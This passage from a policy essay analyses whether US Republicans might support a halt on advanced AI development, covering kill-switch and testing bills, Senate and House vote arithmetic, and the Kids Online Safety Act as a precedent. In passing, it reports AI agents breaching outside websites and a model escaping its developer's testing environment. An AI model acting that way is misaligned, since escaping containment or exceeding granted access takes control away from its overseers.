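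Hawley is the best example of an opponent of preemption whose demands have grown stronger. He defended state laws in June 2025, proposed federal tests that September, and proposed a national data-center moratorium in November 2026. But he proposed the tests, his main measure on advanced AI, only three months after the Senate vote. His later bills concern liability, children and electricity, so he has broadened his program without moving much closer to a halt. Even in September 2026, with public alarm at its height, he described the testing bill modestly, telling Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this work informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

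Governors Cox and Braun have moved further than most senators. In 2025 Republican governors asked Congress not to preempt their states' AI laws, and in November 2026 Cox and Braun helped write principles that include independent safety reviews of advanced models.

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana was not among the nine Republican senators who voiced doubts about the state-law moratorium, but in September 2026 he tried to pass a bill requiring AI systems to have a "kill switch". Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, report that companies would control the switch rather than the government. A company that wanted to keep a dangerous model running could presumably decline to use it.

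Bannon and Beck show that a conservative can support a ban on superintelligence without losing an audience. Bannon could also try to mobilize his viewers again, as his show did against the moratorium in 2025. But a campaign for a halt would have to persuade them to support a detailed law, and Bannon has not said which law he wants.

#### Whether alarming events move politicians

September 2026 was a fair test of whether alarming events move Republicans, because AI agents had breached outside websites and employees of leading labs were publicly warning about human extinction. Solender observes that the parties now cooperate most often during crises. After the Covid pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, Congress passed a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun-safety law in decades, all with votes from both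 parties.

Those laws are an imperfect comparison because President Biden supported all three. The first two mostly provided funding, and none required a leading industry to stop developing its main product.

The events of September prompted some Republicans to act. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, helped found a House caucus for small AI businesses that wants to start work on a federal framework. Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who had already sponsored a kill-switch bill with the Democrat Ted Lieu, is now helping launch a House caucus on AI safety. Houchin had become more outspoken after a model escaped its developer's testing environment in July.

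But other Republicans denied the danger. *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (Lower, 2026) reports that Republican leaders were calling the fear of AI a political hoax. Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can stop, and the Senate blocked it. Even a switch controlled by the companies could not pass that week, so September's warnings had not brought the Senate close to a halt.

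A disaster that killed many people might have a much larger effect, and these cases don't rule that out. The response would depend on which explanation politicians accepted. If they blamed a careless company, liability or mandatory testing would seem like enough. If they blamed a Chinese model, many would want American developers to go faster. They would have a reason to support a halt only if they concluded that no developer could control the next generation of systems.

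### The case against one

The first reason for doubt is that blocking a bill is easier than passing one. A halt would require a new law, because companies may train more capable models until one forbids it. Supporters would have to agree on a definition of the forbidden systems, an agency to enforce the halt and a condition for ending it. Cappelletti notes that lawmakers have struggled to agree even on much less sweeping rules. Kennedy told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably for the rest of the year. The cases strongly support this objection, although the new Democratic majority will make it easier to bring bills to a vote.

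Skeptics can also argue that most Republican demands concern children, electricity bills and local control. Matt Hasan, the economist who criticized Hawley's data-center moratorium, distinguished in Newsweek between "a coalition demanding accountability and one prepared to halt construction nationally". He was talking about data centers, but the distinction matters even more for a halt to AI development. Winning the smaller demands could shrink the group that advocates of a halt hope to recruit, because satisfied parents and neighbors would have little reason to keep campaigning.

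Laws on disclosure and testing would, however, produce evidence. If a verifier licensed under the FRONTIER Act reported that a company could not control its newest model, a Republican who had voted for the audit would find it hard to call the danger a hoax. These laws would also give the government the staff and procedures it would need to enforce a halt. Supporters of a halt therefore have reason to back them, though not every vote for them is a step toward supporting a halt.

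The newest bipartisan group in the House, the AI safety caucus, presents itself as an alternative to a ban. George Whitesides, the California Democrat who is founding it with Moran and Don Beyer of Virginia, told Newsweek that doing nothing or banning AI altogether was "a false choice". Moran may see it differently, but a Republican can now join an AI safety group in Congress without considering a halt.

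Competition with China is the strongest objection to a halt, though it is almost irrelevant to the mildest AI rules. Nobody in the Florida Senate argued that hourly reminders for teenagers would help China. Johnson, Scott and Ernst can argue that the United States would give up its lead if it halted. Most Republican voters also prefer that the United States act independently of other countries on AI regulation.

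One possible compromise would combine limits at home with stricter controls on China's access to AI technology. Amodei said publicly that he was open to a verifiable pause if it was "truly global" and included China, but he thought this unlikely. Instead, he wants democracies to regulate the pace of their own development while restricting chip exports, protecting their labs from theft, and stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has called for an AI pause and a chip ban. Bannon's quarantine would use many of the same controls.

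But Bannon wants the quarantine first, while Amodei and Slotkin would limit American companies at the same time. A Republican who trusted neither Beijing nor the labs might accept Amodei and Slotkin's version if the export controls were strict enough. That would still fall short of an international halt, because Chinese developers could continue with the chips they had.

The last objection is that Republicans seldom defy Trump for long. The July 2025 vote is weak evidence against this, because the White House accepted the Senate's version within hours and the senators did not have to keep up a fight. Utah is a more typical case. House leaders there had defended state authority in a letter, but they did not advance Fiefia's bill after the White House memo. Blackburn named her draft the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, even though it contains liability rules that conflict with the president's framework.

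Hawley and Fiefia show that an individual Republican can persist. Hawley kept proposing AI bills after Trump called the danger a hoax, and Fiefia won a state Senate seat. Neither persuaded many colleagues to take the same risk. Trump's influence may weaken before his term ends in January 2029, because Republicans will choose a new presidential candidate in 2028. Of the four objections, this one is the most likely to lose force within a few years.

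### Votes in the new Congress

Democrats and the two independents who sit with them will have 56 Senate seats, according to the Associated Press count in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026). Ending debate on a bill takes 60 votes, so a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto or approving a treaty takes 67 votes if all 100 senators vote, so the caucus would need 11 of the 44 Republicans, or a quarter of them.

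An override also needs two-thirds of the House, or 290 votes if all 435 members take part. Democrats had won 260 seats by early December, with two races still uncalled (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). They would need between 28 and 30 Republicans, about one in six. The House is the easier chamber for an override, though it has no vote on treaties.

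These are minimums, because they assume that no Democrat votes no. Each one who does adds one to the number of Republicans needed.

| Members of the Democratic caucus who vote no | Republicans needed to end debate | Republicans needed for an override or a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 9 | 16 |
| 10 | 14 | 21 |

It is unrealistic to assume that every Democrat would support a halt. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, describes lawmakers as "all over the map" even within their own parties. Sanders wants superintelligence banned permanently. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia wants a statewide data-center moratorium, but would lift it for projects that do not raise utility bills, pollute or depend on secret deals. A cautious guess is that ten Democrats would vote against a halt.

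The next table lists Republicans who have sponsored a measure at each step. For state authority, it also lists those who voiced doubts about the moratorium in 2025. It includes only Republicans whose current terms run beyond January 2027.

| Demand | Republican senators on record | Enough for 60 with all Democrats? |
|---|---|---|
| State authority | Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, Johnson, Murkowski, Scott, Cramer | Yes |
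| Disclosure and child safety | Blackburn, Hawley, Britt, Curtis | Yes |
| Liability | Blackburn, Hawley | No, two short |
| Mandatory testing | Hawley | No, three short |
| National data-center moratorium | Hawley | No, three short |
| Ban on superintelligence, or a halt | None | No, four short |

Blackburn's place on the list is uncertain because she announced in 2025 that she was running for governor of Tennessee, and she would have to leave the Senate to take office.

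The count for child safety is certainly too low. John Curtis of Utah introduced a bill in June 2026 to make chatbot companies protect children's privacy and give parents more control, with the California Democrat Adam Schiff as lead cosponsor, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Two Senate committees also unanimously approved AI child-safety measures in 2026, so their Republican members supported at least sending those bills to the floor. It would not be surprising if eleven Republicans, enough to override a veto, voted for a child-safety law.

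The other numbers could also rise. Some Republicans who have never sponsored a testing bill might vote for one, particularly if Thune and Klobuchar's bill included tests. Three more votes is not many, but a halt would need eleven Republicans to survive a veto, even if every Democrat supported it, and has none so far.

In July 2025 Democrats needed at least four Republicans to remove the moratorium. From January, their majority will let them defeat a preemption bill without any Republican votes and keep it off the Senate floor. Republicans who oppose preemption will then matter mainly for passing new laws, on which they have been least united.

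#### Ways around the vote requirements

With a simple majority, Democrats could abolish the 60-vote requirement and then pass a bill without any Republicans, but Trump could still veto it. He vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him only once, on the annual defense bill in January 2021, when he had less than three weeks left in office. Supporters of AI rules could therefore attach them to the next defense bill, as Republican leaders tried to do with preemption in 2025. A testing program might pass that way, but a halt would be such a large addition that it could endanger the whole bill.

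A treaty also needs a president to negotiate it and submit it to the Senate, so while Trump is in office, even 67 votes would not be enough without his cooperation. A later president could instead ask Congress to approve an agreement with China by ordinary law. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993, with only 61 votes in the Senate. At the 2027 numbers, that route would lower the minimum number of Republican votes from eleven to four, but only if the whole Democratic caucus agreed.

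The executive branch can act faster, as the June restrictions on Anthropic showed. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek she was unsure whether any legal mechanism exists for an industry-wide pause. She expected narrower restraints, such as product liability and tighter export controls.

### The Kids Online Safety Act as a precedent

The campaign for the Kids Online Safety Act brought together many of the people who later defeated the state-law moratorium. Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the bill in February 2022. Its central provision would require social media companies to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of a larger package, but the House never voted on it.

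A year later, Blackburn and child-safety groups helped block the moratorium. Their alliance had shown that it could stop a deal it considered bad, and it had a popular bill ready.

The House and Senate still could not agree on a children's online safety bill. On June 29, 2026, the House "overwhelmingly approved" its own package (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). It left out the duty of reasonable care, and senators from both parties called the result inadequate (Birnbaum, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, 2026). On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its stronger version, along with new rules for AI companies, including "family accounts" that would let parents manage a child's use of a chatbot. But the Senate would still have to reconcile its bill with the House's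 (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

More than four years after the bill's introduction, nearly everyone in Congress had voted for some form of online child safety, but the two chambers still disagreed about the most important provision. Advocates of a halt will probably face the same difficulty. Republicans might agree that superintelligence is dangerous but disagree about the computing threshold, the power of a new department, or what China must do first. Winning a large majority can also require weakening the bill. Many members might vote for a "ban on superintelligence" that let each company decide whether its own model qualified, but such a ban might do very little to stop development.

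In most respects, the child-safety bill should be easier to pass than a halt. It would protect children, which everyone wants to do, and it would leave the companies in business. Foreign rivals would also gain little if American teenagers spent less time on social media. The bill's slow progress is a bad sign for a halt, which has none of these advantages.

The comparison is less discouraging in other ways. Social media companies fought the duty of care, but some AI lab leaders have asked for a slower pace, so their industry might be less united against a limit that applied to everyone. The harms of social media also accumulated gradually, while an AI disaster could happen in a day and put far more pressure on the House to act.

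Presidential support can also make a large difference. The Take It Down Act, the 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent, had Cruz as its Senate sponsor and Melania Trump as its most prominent campaigner. It passed the House 409 to 2, and Trump signed it four months after taking office. Its subject was much narrower than the Kids Online Safety Act's, which also helped it pass quickly. But it let Republicans restrict technology companies without opposing Trump, which a halt would not do while he calls the danger a hoax.
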